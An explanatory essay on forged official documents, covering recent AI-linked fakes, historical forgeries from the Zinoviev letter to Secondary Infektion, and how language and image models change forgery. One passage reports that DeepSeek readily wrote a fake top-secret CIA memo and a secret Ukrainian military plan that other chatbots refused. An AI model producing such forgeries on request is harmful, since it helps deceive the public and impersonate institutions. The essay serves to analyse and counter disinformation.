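# Language models and forged official documents

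## What a forged official document is and how it works on people

A forged official document is a text or image falsely presented as the work of a government, court, military, intelligence service or similar body. People forged these documents long before computers existed, but language models can now write them and image models can draw them at almost no cost. However the document is made, the forger relies on readers' trust in the institution it names.

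A forged memo about an "unidentified humanoid" shows how such documents work on people. On 8 May 2026 the US Department of War began publishing government files on unidentified anomalous phenomena, the official term for UFOs, and promised more on a rolling basis. Five days later an X account posted a picture of a memo titled "Department of War" and dated 14 January 1994, and claimed the Pentagon had released it. For the Lead Stories fact check *Memo About 'Unidentified Humanoid' Is NOT Real Department Of War Document*, Payne searched the official site for 1994 and found a report from pilots who saw an object over Kazakhstan on 27 January of that year, but nothing about a humanoid.

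That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the department kept adding files after the May search, including an eighth batch on 20 November according to David (2026), in *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*. The title "Department of War" is much stronger evidence against the document. In 1994 the department was called the Department of Defense, and the older name came back only in 2025, as a secondary title. The yellowed edges and old-fashioned typefaces also suit a film prop better than an office of the mid-1990s, when word processors had largely replaced typewriters. Payne suspects that an AI model made the picture but does not establish it, since a page of text offers few visual clues either way.

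The memo's title gives readers a reason to believe what would otherwise be a stranger's story about a humanoid, but the department did not put the title there. This is borrowed authority, the trust readers give a document because of the institution it names, even though that institution did not issue it. The person who posted the memo also took advantage of the timing. The Department of War counted over a billion hits on the official site by 22 May, so many people were expecting strange files that month.

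The department did little to vouch for what its files said. Binkley and Kim (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs* that it said it had not yet analysed many of them and told the public to draw its own conclusions. Even if a file was genuine, it would have been wrong to believe its account just because the Pentagon had released it.

### Four kinds of document

Whether the named body issued a document and whether its contents are true are separate questions. Keeping them apart gives four kinds of document.

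Some documents are wholly invented, as the humanoid memo almost certainly was. Another example is a letter that circulated around the start of September 2026, supposedly from the UK Ministry of Defence, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered military veterans to deploy to Ukraine. Lead Stories' *Image Does NOT Show Real U.K. PM Andy Burnham's Order Deploying Veterans* (2026) found several inconsistencies in the letter and reported that it apparently came from a self-described satire account. When other people repost such an image, the "satire" label on the original account's profile does not appear with it.

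A forger can also alter a genuine document by changing one figure in a table or one name in a list, or by adding a paragraph. A careful reader who checks the file number, the signatory and the layout will find them all correct, and may then assume that the altered part is genuine too. A reader who has the original can spot the change at once by comparing the two.

Other items are falsely attributed, meaning that they already existed and someone names the wrong source for them. On 10 May 2026, a post on X presented a photo of a star-shaped object over water as part of the government's UFO files. Tereszcuk (2026) found in *Photo Of Star-Shaped Object Was NOT Released In Department Of War UFO* that the photo had been online since 9 April, a month before the files were released. Presenting it this way required a false caption but no forging skill.

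Finally, a document can be genuine and inaccurate. The released files include a memo of 19 October 1966 from the FBI's San Francisco office to the director, J. Edgar Hoover. According to the website Attack of the Fanboy, it relays witnesses' reports of crewmen about four feet tall in what looked like space suits. Fliegerfaust, another website, pointed out that this material was old and had been repackaged. The memo is good evidence that the FBI recorded such reports, but it does very little to show that the crewmen existed. Institutions can also create and issue false material themselves. In January 2026 the White House responded to criticism over an altered image by saying that "the memes will continue", according to Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026).

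A forged official document can be invented, altered or falsely attributed. A genuine document that contains inaccuracies is not a forgery, but it can mislead just as badly, and proving its origin does not correct the inaccuracies.

### Public notices and supposed leaks

Forgers also choose between imitating something public and imitating something secret, and the choice decides how easily anyone can check the result.

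In early December 2026 the Mississippi Department of Public Safety warned residents about a fake safety advisory in the name of Governor Tate Reeves, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026). The advisory announced statewide restrictions on trail rides, bonfires and other large outdoor events from 1 January 2027. State seals, agency identifiers, an invented signature and a QR code made it look real, according to an incident register entry, Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*. The department said the document had no legal force and told people to check announcements through official channels. It is unknown how long the fake circulated before the warning. When someone forged a mask notice in Reeves's name in 2020, the state disowned it the day after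 it appeared on Facebook, going by PolitiFact's dates.

A supposed leak is harder to deal with. On 17 November 2026 an X user posted what looked like an internal message from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal law-enforcement agency. It warned staff that Apple's iOS 27 update made iPhones record nearby conversations and send transcripts to Apple for advertising. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) ran the picture through four detectors, all of which rated it very likely AI-generated. One of them, SynthID, which looks for hidden patterns (watermarks) that mark content as AI output, indicated that the picture had been made or edited with OpenAI's tools. This is strong evidence that AI was used on the picture, but weaker evidence that the wording was invented, since someone could in principle have used the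 same tools to redraw a real message. The agency's parent department could have said whether the message was real, but neither it nor Apple had replied when the fact-check was published.

An agency's silence would be strong evidence that a public notice is forged, but it reveals very little about a leak, because agencies often refuse to discuss internal papers. Suppose, for illustration, that 99 of every 100 genuine state advisories appear on the state's website within a day, and that forged ones never do. A missing advisory is then 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 times as likely if the document is forged as if it is genuine. Suppose also that an agency confirms only 5 of every 100 genuine leaks within a day, and never confirms forged ones. Silence after a leak is then only 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as likely if the document is forged. A reader who began at even odds would end up 99% sure that the advisory was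 fake, but only 51% sure that the leak was.

The humanoid memo looked like a secret file, but the poster said it had been released, so Payne could search an archive for it. If the poster had claimed to have smuggled it out, Payne would have had only the evidence in the memo itself, mainly the wrong department name.

### The tools and the operations

A language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions. It can produce a whole memo by adding one piece after another, and it can easily reproduce the layout of official documents because they follow set formats. Nothing in this process checks whether the contents are true unless someone adds that step.

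An image model learns from pictures paired with descriptions and generates new pictures on request. It can draw a document's letterhead, seal and signature, and the creases in the paper. Current models can also fill a page with legible text, as the Homeland Security picture shows.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. A company that offers its model only as an online service can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a developer can't do either once a user is running a downloaded copy.

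Many forgeries are one-off hoaxes, but others are part of an influence operation, an organised attempt to change opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents for one such operation in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

Investigators commonly use the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation has spread. The researcher Ben Nimmo proposed it in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings, 2020) and explained it again, with examples, in the essay collection *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022). The scale counts the platforms an operation is on and the communities that see it. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news.

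| Category | How far the operation has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly without any response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
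| Four | Mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities and other high-profile people | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, unveiling leaks that Secondary Infektion had planted |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

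OpenAI uses the scale in its own reports. In August 2026 it described a Russian campaign that had built up a sham research institute, and placed the campaign at the low end of Category Three (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

Nimmo describes what the scale measures as "potential impact". An operation cannot influence people who never see it, but many people who do see it do not change their minds. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) argues that reach and platform statistics are intermediate quantities, and that an effect is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened anyway. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale also works badly for operations that do not need a wide audience. An extreme case would be a forged intelligence assessment that reaches one minister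 and changes one decision. An investigator would find almost nothing to score until that decision came to light.

### From a forgery to its effect

What matters in the end is how much forged documents change what people believe or do. Five quantities go into that:

**expected effect = forgeries attempted × chance that a carrier passes one on × people reached × change in belief or action per person × share of that change that survives correction**

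A carrier is a journalist, official, institution or popular account that passes a forgery on to its own audience. "People reached" means the audience of a forgery that a carrier has picked up. The expression is a way to keep track of the five terms, and nobody has good measurements of all of them for any real campaign. It is mainly useful for identifying which terms an argument about cheap forgery must address.

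AI most obviously raises the number of attempts. Suppose a forger makes 10 documents, each with a 1 in 100 chance of finding a carrier. A carrier brings 50,000 readers, 2% of them change their minds, and half of those stay persuaded after a correction. The expected number of people who stay persuaded is 10 × 0.01 × 50,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 50. If the forger makes 1,000 documents and nothing else changes, it rises to 5,000.

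If the chance of finding a carrier is only one in a million, ten documents persuade 0.005 people on average, and a thousand persuade 0.5. The total is a hundred times larger but still less than one person. Some real campaigns similarly fail to spread. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to produce comments and images about American technology policy, with no meaningful spread beyond their initial audience.

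Producing many forgeries can do harm even if most reach few people, because a rare one may reach millions. If 999 of 1,000 forgeries reach 100 people each and one reaches five million, the average is about 5,100, nearly all of it from the single hit. Secondary Infektion roughly followed this pattern, staying in Category Two for years and jumping once to Category Five, just before a general election. A forger who is waiting for one hit gets another chance with each attempt, so it helps to be able to make a thousand with little effort.

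The five terms also change together, so an estimate that varies one and holds the rest fixed can be badly wrong. When a newspaper takes a forgery at face value, more people read the forgery, and the newspaper's credibility increases its effect on each of them. Corrections can also backfire by drawing attention to the forgery. Nimmo suggests that investigators who find a Category Three operation tell the platforms first and delay telling the public, since publicity could push the operation into Category Four.

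Producing many forgeries has drawbacks for the forger too. If editors see a hundred fake memos a week, they will probably trust the next one less, so the forger is less likely to find someone to pass it on. Each attempt also gives investigators more material to study. Analysts could expose Secondary Infektion's part in the British election leak because they had already catalogued its habits from earlier forgeries that almost nobody read.

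## What forgeries achieved before AI, and why

Secondary Infektion's operators reached a national audience once in six years, and that time they used apparently genuine papers. Some earlier forgers did far better with a single document. None of them had a language model, so their results are a baseline for judging what language models add.

### The Zinoviev letter

Britain's first Labour government, under Ramsay MacDonald, fell on 8 October 1924, and an election followed on the 29th. Four days before the vote, the *Daily Mail* published a letter in the name of Grigory Zinoviev, head of the Comintern, the Soviet body that guided communist parties abroad. In it, Zinoviev supposedly told British communists to stir up insurrection in the armed forces and among munitions workers, while publicly supporting a trade treaty with Russia and a large loan to it, both of which were controversial for MacDonald's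 government.

According to Judd's *Fraud and forgery*, the Riga station of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) sent a translated copy of the letter on 2 October to the service's London headquarters, which received it a week later. Nobody has ever seen an original. Gill Bennett, then chief historian of the Foreign Office, investigated the affair in the late 1990s for the foreign secretary, Robin Cook. Lexden (2024) quotes her conclusion that the letter was unlikely to be genuine. She thought that Ivan Pokrovsky, an anti-Bolshevik Russian spy, might well have forged it, and that British intelligence officials in Riga at least knew.

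The Zinoviev letter was convincing because the Comintern had sent many letters like it, and because a translated copy gave sceptics no paper, ink or signature to examine. The *Mail*, which published it, sold nearly two million copies a day. According to PoliticsHome, the paper's editor shared the text with rival papers the day before publication, so every newspaper had the story on 25 October. The leaker's identity is uncertain. The Independent's *Official*, a news report on Bennett's inquiry, named a Foreign Office official with debts from currency speculation as a possible seller. It also reported that intelligence chiefs probably knew the letter was a fake. Bennett later said, more cautiously, that nobody can rule out that British officials were involved.

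The Soviet representative in London and Zinoviev both denied the letter immediately. The representative called it "an impudent forgery", and the University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* lists a telegram from Zinoviev, received on 26 October, that called it a "gross falsification". These denials did little to settle whether the letter was genuine, because both men would have denied a genuine letter too. A cabinet committee failed to reach a firm conclusion before MacDonald resigned. The official finding that the letter was probably forged came about 75 years after the letter was published.

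In Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* (2024), Bennett rejects the common claim that the letter cost Labour the election. Labour polled a million more votes than in the election that had brought it to power. The Conservatives, who had split over free trade in 1923, had reunited and "were always going to win". MacDonald was outraged by how people used the letter, but did not blame it for his defeat.

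Lexden, a Conservative peer and historian, makes a narrower claim, that the letter helped to drive nervous Liberal voters to the Conservatives. That is plausible, since the Liberals fell from 158 seats to 40. But those voters had other reasons to move, and Britain had no opinion polls in 1924 that could separate the letter's influence from everything else. Historians can show smaller effects. The letter filled the newspapers at the end of the campaign, embarrassed Labour and gave the party a lasting grievance. Bennett finds that someone has raised it in Parliament and the press in every decade since.

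### Soviet forgeries of American documents

During the Cold War, American officials detected three or four forged US documents a year between 1945 and 1975, and about twice as many a year after 1976. The US International Communication Agency, which ran American information programmes abroad, gave these figures in a February 1982 report (in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze*, 1982). It attributed most of the forgeries to the Soviet Union and some to East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

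The most widely used of these forgeries was a US Army field manual, FM 30-31B, with instructions for Army intelligence on subverting officials in friendly countries. It advised using far-left groups to protect American interests wherever communists were close to entering government. According to Macbain (1981), a communist agent obtained FM 30-31A, a genuine classified manual signed by General William Westmoreland, and the forgers then rewrote its contents, copied its typeface and gave the result a new number.

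A press account in the CIA Reading Room calls the forged manual unusually sophisticated, while the Reagan Library report describes "a rather fuzzy photocopy" of a typewritten document. All the accounts agree that the forgers made a bad mistake by stamping it "TOP SECRET", a classification the Army never gave to field manuals. Macbain suggests they did this to attract attention.

The manual took three years to find a large audience. A Turkish newspaper mentioned it in March 1975 but didn't print a copy. In September 1976 someone left a photocopy on a noticeboard at the Philippine embassy in Bangkok, with an anonymous note to President Marcos, which also attracted little attention. (The US State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* (1983) dates this to 1975, but the covering letter it reproduces is from 1976.) The Bangkok attempt did lead to the manual being exposed as a forgery, about eighteen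 months after the newspaper first mentioned it.

Then in March 1978 the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group, kidnapped the politician Aldo Moro, whom they later murdered. That September a Spanish communist and a Cuban intelligence officer got the manual printed in two Spanish publications. Soviet propagandists used it to argue that the United States was behind the killing. The manual, or articles about it, eventually appeared in more than 20 countries, nearly always after the forgery had been exposed, and a Maltese newspaper was still using it in January 1982.

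The manual certainly caused trouble for American diplomats, since several governments asked Washington about it, but none of these accounts identifies a government that changed its policy because of it. *Actions to Promote Discord* (Mitrokhin, 2007) describes KGB operations in Turkey that used altered and fabricated letters. The KGB's Ankara station made bolder claims for this work, including credit for the removal of a foreign minister, but it was reporting to Moscow on its own success and had every reason to exaggerate.

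In late 1976 someone sent NATO's secretary general and several West European governments an altered State Department airgram (a message sent by air mail). The forgers had added instructions to gather information on ways of bribing European officials. The copies were barely legible, and titles such as "President" were not capitalized. London's *Sunday Times* reported the allegations and identified the document as a forgery. The Soviet news agency TASS then repeated the newspaper's story but left out that the document was forged. American officials considered the forgery a success despite its many errors.

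The other two failed. In July 1978 correspondents in Paris received a fake interview in which Vice President Walter Mondale insulted the Israeli and Egyptian leaders. It had spelling and grammar mistakes, and nobody in the media used it. Around the end of that year some Belgian ministers received a letter on US Air Force letterhead about weapons for Zaire. The agency thought the sender might have hoped the Belgian government would publish it. The Belgians were immediately suspicious, asked the Americans about the letter and kept it private.

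### The Niger uranium papers

The Niger papers appeared to show that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. They reached the US embassy in Rome in October 2002. According to Talking Points Memo, the Senate Intelligence Committee did not investigate who had forged them, because one of its members had asked the FBI to do so.

The forgeries were poorly made. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, a State Department intelligence analyst noticed on first seeing them that a validation stamp looked odd. A companion paper outlined a joint military campaign against the world's major powers by Iraq and Iran, which were bitter enemies, to be run from Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst called it "completely implausible", and since the papers looked alike and had the same source, all of them were suspect.

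The analyst's doubts had little effect on what the government said in public. In December 2002 the State Department posted a fact sheet with the uranium allegation before its own analysts' corrections had got through. On 13 January 2003 the analyst emailed colleagues to explain why the purchase agreement was probably "a hoax", according to passages from the Senate report in The Brad Blog's *White House went back to Intelligence Community again and again*. The CIA analyst who received the email realised he did not have the papers, and the agency got copies three days later. On 28 January President George W. Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

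Officials in Washington were mostly passing on a claim, and many of them had never examined the papers that supported it. Someone who has read only a summary can't notice signs of forgery such as an odd stamp. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* reports that the Senate committee faulted the CIA for failing to obtain and examine the papers until well after they became available.

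In February the Americans gave the papers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and expressed some doubts about them. Inspectors compared their form, format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March the agency's head told the Security Council that the papers were "not authentic" (IAEA, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*). Four days later the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the finding. This was five months after the papers reached the embassy, but only about a month after the inspectors received them. The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March.

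It is hard to support the claim in some accounts that the papers were a cause of the war, because suspicion about uranium predated their arrival in Rome and uranium was only one part of the case for war. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* lists CIA reports from October 2001 and February 2002 on a Niger deal. According to a Senate committee conclusion in the Congressional Record, analysts could reasonably suspect, based on CIA reporting and other intelligence, that Iraq was trying to buy uranium.

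On the other hand, the earlier reports may not have been independent of the forgery. The October 2001 report described an agreement to ship "several tons" of uranium, and the CIA used the same phrase to describe the deal in the forged papers. If the same forger was behind both, the forged claim had influenced Washington for a year before anyone there saw the papers. Still, the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) pointed out that the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never tried to import uranium.

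### The Killian memos

On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election, the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* showed memos supposedly written in the early 1970s by Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Killian, who had commanded George W. Bush in the Texas Air National Guard. They suggested that Bush had neglected his duties and that Killian was under pressure to overlook it. A retired Guard officer had given CBS the copies and misled the network about where he got them. Nobody has established who made the memos.

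Within hours, people online pointed out that the letter spacing and the small raised "th" looked like they came from a modern word processor rather than a 1972 office typewriter. CBS defended the memos for twelve days and then said it could not vouch for them.

The network asked Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, and Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, to find out what had gone wrong. In their 224-page report, published in January 2005, they stopped short of declaring the memos forged but concluded that CBS had failed to follow basic journalistic standards. PBS NewsHour (2005) reported that they found "at least four factors" behind the failure: a new management team, the staff's great deference to the anchor Dan Rather and a respected producer, pressure to beat competitors, and the team's zealous belief that the story was true.

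CBS had safeguards, but they did not stop the story. The president of CBS News had urged caution before the broadcast. The programme also had an expert, Marcel Matley, but Thornburgh and Boccardi noted in The New York Review of Books that he was the only one the broadcast referred to. They were replying to a critic, James Goodale, who had claimed that they never interviewed CBS's principal expert, and they said they had interviewed Matley at length.

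Bush won the election, and nobody has shown that the memos shifted votes either way. The clearest damage was to CBS, which had aired the memos. The network ousted four people, as PBS NewsHour reported on the day the findings came out. Rather had already announced that he would step down as anchor, though he insisted that this had nothing to do with the memos, according to CBS News.

### Secondary Infektion and the trade papers

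Secondary Infektion differs from the other cases because investigators tried to catalogue everything its operators had posted, including the failures. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, a report for the network-analysis firm Graphika, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) found at least 2,500 items in seven languages, posted on more than 300 platforms and forums between January 2014 and early 2020. More than 250 were suspected forgeries, including letters, tweets and blog posts in the names of American, British, German and Ukrainian officials. The operation ran from Russia, but the investigators could not determine which organisation was behind it.

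Many of the forgeries were careless. To fake a blog post by the Swedish politician Carl Bildt, forgers apparently put new text into a screenshot of his blog but left the original headline, which was about Syria. A letter forged in the name of the American senator Bob Corker contained the awkward phrase "repeated failures of Ukraine to adhere to previously reached agreements". Ukraine's finance minister, Natalia Jaresko, corrected the formatting of a fake letter in her name and publicly mocked its English.

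The distribution was worse than the writing. The operators typically created an account, posted one article and abandoned the account within an hour, so they never built a following. Many Reddit forums automatically rejected their posts because the accounts were new, but the operators kept using the same method. Secrecy was probably one motive, and Facebook took more than five years to expose the first accounts, in May 2019. But people who noticed individual forgeries often ridiculed them immediately.

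Almost none of the 2,500 items got measurable engagement. A fake letter about a Nobel Peace Prize for Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, was among the more successful. The conspiracy theorist David Icke spread it, a Canadian conspiracy website treated it as genuine, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered it in three languages. Only the Italian version omitted the Ukrainian government's statement that the letter was a fake.

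If none of 250 forgeries entered mainstream debate in the country it targeted, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule. The rule assumes that the attempts were independent and had similar chances of success. These attempts were not really independent, because the operators kept repeating one bad method, so the figure applies to that method and not to forgery in general.

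The exception was a set of UK-US trade documents. In October 2019 the operators posted them on Reddit, with a commentary in clumsy English ("Great Britain is standing on her knees"), and promoted them in German on other sites. One Twitter account repeatedly tagged British politicians and journalists. As far as Nimmo and colleagues could establish, the leak gained attention only after somebody emailed it to British activists and to the Labour Party. Labour's leader, Jeremy Corbyn, unveiled the documents shortly before the December general election and received widespread coverage, but Labour lost the election.

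The trade papers' authenticity must have helped them succeed, since Corbyn could hold them up without the government being able to disown them. But authenticity wasn't enough by itself, because hardly anyone read the same papers while they were on Reddit. Unlike the forgeries, they also concerned a live election issue, suited an opposition party's campaign, and were emailed to people who could use them.

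### Workmanship or a willing carrier

| Case | Who made it | Workmanship | Who carried it | Time to exposure | Effect that can be shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zinoviev letter, 1924 | Unproven, possibly Ivan Pokrovsky | Plausible text, no original to examine | MI6, then the *Daily Mail* and the rest of the press | Denials within a day or so, official finding after about 75 years | Dominated the end of a campaign and embarrassed Labour; no good evidence that it decided the election |
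| FM 30-31B, from 1975 | Soviet services, according to US agencies | Based on a genuine manual, with an impossible classification | Newspapers in more than 20 countries | About 18 months, before its widest spread | Official inquiries and years of reuse; no known change of policy |
| Niger papers, 2002 | Not established | Poor | US officials, mostly passing on the claim without the papers | About five months | Supported a suspicion that already existed; its separate effect is unclear |
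| Killian memos, 2004 | Not established | Poor typography | CBS News | Doubts within hours, retreat after 12 days | Damage to CBS; no measured effect on votes |
| Secondary Infektion's forgeries, 2014–2020 | Unidentified operators in Russia | Often clumsy | Fringe websites and some Russian outlets | Over five years for the operation, often much less for single items | Almost none |
| UK-US trade papers, 2019 | Apparently genuine | Not applicable | The Labour Party, then national media | Graphika linked the leak to a suspected Russian operation within weeks | National coverage; no shown effect on the result |

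Workmanship alone does not explain why some forgeries succeeded. If it did, crude forgeries would fail and good ones would spread. The Mondale interview and Secondary Infektion fit this pattern, but the Niger papers and the Killian memos do not. Both contained mistakes that a specialist or an attentive amateur could spot quickly, yet they influenced what powerful institutions told the public. The airgram was barely legible, but American officials thought it had worked.

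The alternative explanation, that a forgery needs a carrier who is both willing to use it and trusted by the audience, fits better. The *Mail* wanted Labour to lose and had nearly two million buyers. CBS had a famous anchor and a team that was sure of its story. Secondary Infektion found willing carriers, such as Icke and Sputnik, but most people in the target countries did not trust them. The Belgian ministers had the necessary authority but did not want to use the letter.

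This comparison risks being circular, because any forgery that reached millions of people must have had a carrier. A fairer test keeps the document the same and changes how it spreads. FM 30-31B attracted little attention in Turkey and Bangkok, then spread widely after the Spanish press printed it. The trade papers had no effect on Reddit, then became national news through Labour. The quality of the documents cannot explain either change. Timing might partly explain them, since FM 30-31B took off after a notorious murder and the trade papers just before an election. But timing probably matters largely because carriers want a document more when it bears on current news.

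Workmanship still matters, because a forgery has to survive the carrier's checks. Carriers check less the more they want the document to be true. An eager newspaper may ask one expert, while a suspicious ministry will ask the supposed author. The US State Department similarly wrote in 1983 that a forgery's success often depended as much on the recipient's "mental predisposition" as on the forger's skill.

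Good workmanship may help a forgery last more than it helps it spread. The evidence against the Killian memos was in the memos themselves, and CBS stopped defending them in under two weeks. The Zinoviev letter contained so few clues that investigators were still arguing about it decades later. A forgery can also last without convincing experts, as FM 30-31B did. News of its exposure in one country did not reach readers in the next, and some people who did hear about it believed the manual anyway.

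### The missing forgeries

This evidence covers only forgeries that somebody noticed. The US State Department acknowledged in September 1983 that its account of Soviet operations was "necessarily limited" to those already exposed in public. Two groups are missing from such a record, and their absence distorts it in opposite directions.

The first is the forgotten failures. Many forgeries like the Zinoviev letter circulated in the 1920s, according to The Spectator's *The Zinoviev Letter*, some of them by fraudsters who sold to any intelligence service or newspaper that would pay. Hardly anyone remembers the others. Suppose that forgers make 1,000 documents, of which 10 fool a major carrier, and that historians know about 8 of those 10 but only 40 of the 990 failures. The recorded success rate is then 17% (8 of 48), when the real rate is 1%. Even the Graphika catalogue has this problem. Nimmo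 and colleagues thought that platforms had probably deleted a good part of the operation's output, and the deleted posts are unlikely to have been its successes.

The second group is successful forgeries that nobody detected. Some forgers never wanted publicity. The US State Department noted that when a forgery circulates privately among a few leaders, its supposed author often gets no chance to deny it, and the damage is harder to assess. A forgery that convinced its reader may still be on file as a genuine document. Intelligence services have certainly fallen for many forgeries. The historian Christopher Andrew, quoted by Statewatch, found that a substantial number of anti-Soviet forgeries had deceived the Foreign Office in 1921, three years before the Zinoviev letter.

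These missing successes weaken the argument that workmanship matters little, because investigators catch crude forgeries more easily than good ones. Suppose that 20 forgeries succeed, half of them crude and half excellent, and that investigators expose 9 of the crude ones and 2 of the excellent ones. Crude forgeries then make up 82% of the known successes, and workmanship seems not to matter, even if it greatly helped the eight excellent ones that nobody caught. The Niger papers and the Killian memos show that poor work can succeed, but not how much more often good work does. The histories of FM 30-31B and the trade papers are less affected by this problem, because each compares a document with itself.

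Estimates of what forgeries achieved are biased because nearly everyone who makes such estimates has a reason to aim high. The KGB station in Ankara wanted credit from Moscow. Labour supporters in 1924 wanted an explanation for losing the election. The Soviet Union's opponents had motives too. Lawmakers released a CIA study that praised "near-flawless" Soviet forgeries while Congress was debating whether to give the CIA more freedom in covert operations, according to the CIA Reading Room's *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style*.

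The rise in detected forgeries after 1976 is hard to interpret. The Reagan Library report links it to worsening relations between the superpowers, which is plausible, but officials who expect forgeries also look harder for them. The volume was much higher later. Secondary Infektion produced 250 forgeries in about six years, or roughly 40 a year from one operation, compared with perhaps six to eight detected forgeries of US documents a year in the late 1970s. Its operators did this without generative AI, and the extra volume brought them almost no readers.

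## What language models change in making a forgery

Secondary Infektion's forgers often gave themselves away with clumsy English, which a language model can now correct in seconds. But a convincing official document also has to follow the institution's style, have a believable layout and seal, contain some knowledge that only an insider would have, and agree with the real record of names, dates and events. Current models imitate official style well, but they are less reliable on fine visual detail and on names, dates and events, and they have no access to an agency's secrets.

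### Language and institutional style

Clumsy language used to be one of investigators' best clues. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, lists stilted phrasing, mistranslated idioms and identical text pasted across many accounts among the signs that gave earlier operations away, and expected language models to avoid most of them. Later work supports this, including a 2025 study whose title states its main finding, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), another study found AI-written election disinformation indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases it evaluated. Official memos are probably easier to imitate than journalism, because they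 follow fixed formats and readers don't expect lively writing.

Shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new chatbot in January 2025, Ilan Manor, a scholar of digital diplomacy, asked it, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to write a top-secret US intelligence memo on the origin of COVID-19. The memo was to be based on a conspiracy theory in which Washington blames China to hide a leak from a British laboratory. ChatGPT and Copilot refused, but DeepSeek wrote the memo within seconds, according to Manor's account, republished in BIDD's *DeepSeek*. DeepSeek also immediately produced a secret Ukrainian plan to retake Crimea, which other models had refused to write.

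Both documents look like the work of a bureaucracy, with numbered sections, an even tone and a senior official's name or title at the bottom. Manor thought that both could easily fool average internet users, though the CIA memo would still need a few changes and an official-looking page. However, Manor does not report showing the memos to any readers. A couple of requests by one person are also too few to show how often each chatbot would refuse.

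The style is convincing but generic. The COVID-19 memo explains the whole conspiracy from the beginning, including its ethical drawbacks, to readers who would already have been part of it. A real internal paper would leave most of that unstated.

### Inside knowledge and the real record

DeepSeek's memos also contain factual errors. The first gives the CIA's "Directorate of Intelligence" as its source, but the CIA renamed that directorate in 2015, more than four years before the pandemic. The memo also has a virus leaking from a toxicology laboratory, where scientists would normally study poisons. The Ukrainian plan ends with the name of a supposed chief of the general staff who never held the post.

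Language models make errors like these because they produce likely text, and a likely name can be the wrong one. Decades of declassified CIA papers carry the directorate's old name, so it probably appeared far more often than the new one in the model's training data. The humanoid memo had the opposite problem, with a department name from 2025 on a page dated 1994.

Newer models that can search the web should make fewer such mistakes, since the names of directorates and generals are public. But a long document gives a model many chances to be wrong. Suppose a memo contains 40 checkable details and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the memo has no errors is 0.98^40, or about 45%. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, the chance rises to 82%. An error only matters if somebody looks for it. The Niger papers had glaring errors, and the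 uranium claim still reached a presidential speech.

A web search cannot find facts that nobody has published, but a model can invent them. It can make up a file number in the right format, and a journalist will have no way to tell. The agency can look the number up in its own register, but agencies often decline to discuss supposed leaks. Invented inside details therefore fool outsiders more easily than the institution itself.

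A forger who wants real inside details still has to steal them, buy them or get them from a contact. An agent obtained the genuine manual behind FM 30-31B, and Secondary Infektion used apparently authentic trade papers in its one national success. A language model makes it easier to add a false paragraph in matching prose, but only once someone has the original.

### Layout, seals and fine detail

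In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (January 2026), Alexander Vinogradov tested publicly available image models on identity documents, which are much harder to forge than a memo. The models included Stable Diffusion, Flux, Qwen and Google's Nano Banana, and were given no further training. The four tasks were drawing an identity document from a written description, placing a clean document template in a realistic photo, replacing the portrait, and adding text. Vinogradov then inspected the results as a document examiner would, paying attention to printing methods, materials and security features.

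The documents drawn from scratch had the most obvious faults. Many had letters that looked like writing but meant nothing, and the cards often looked too clean and flat to be real. When the request mentioned California, several models added bears, presumably because the state flag has one.

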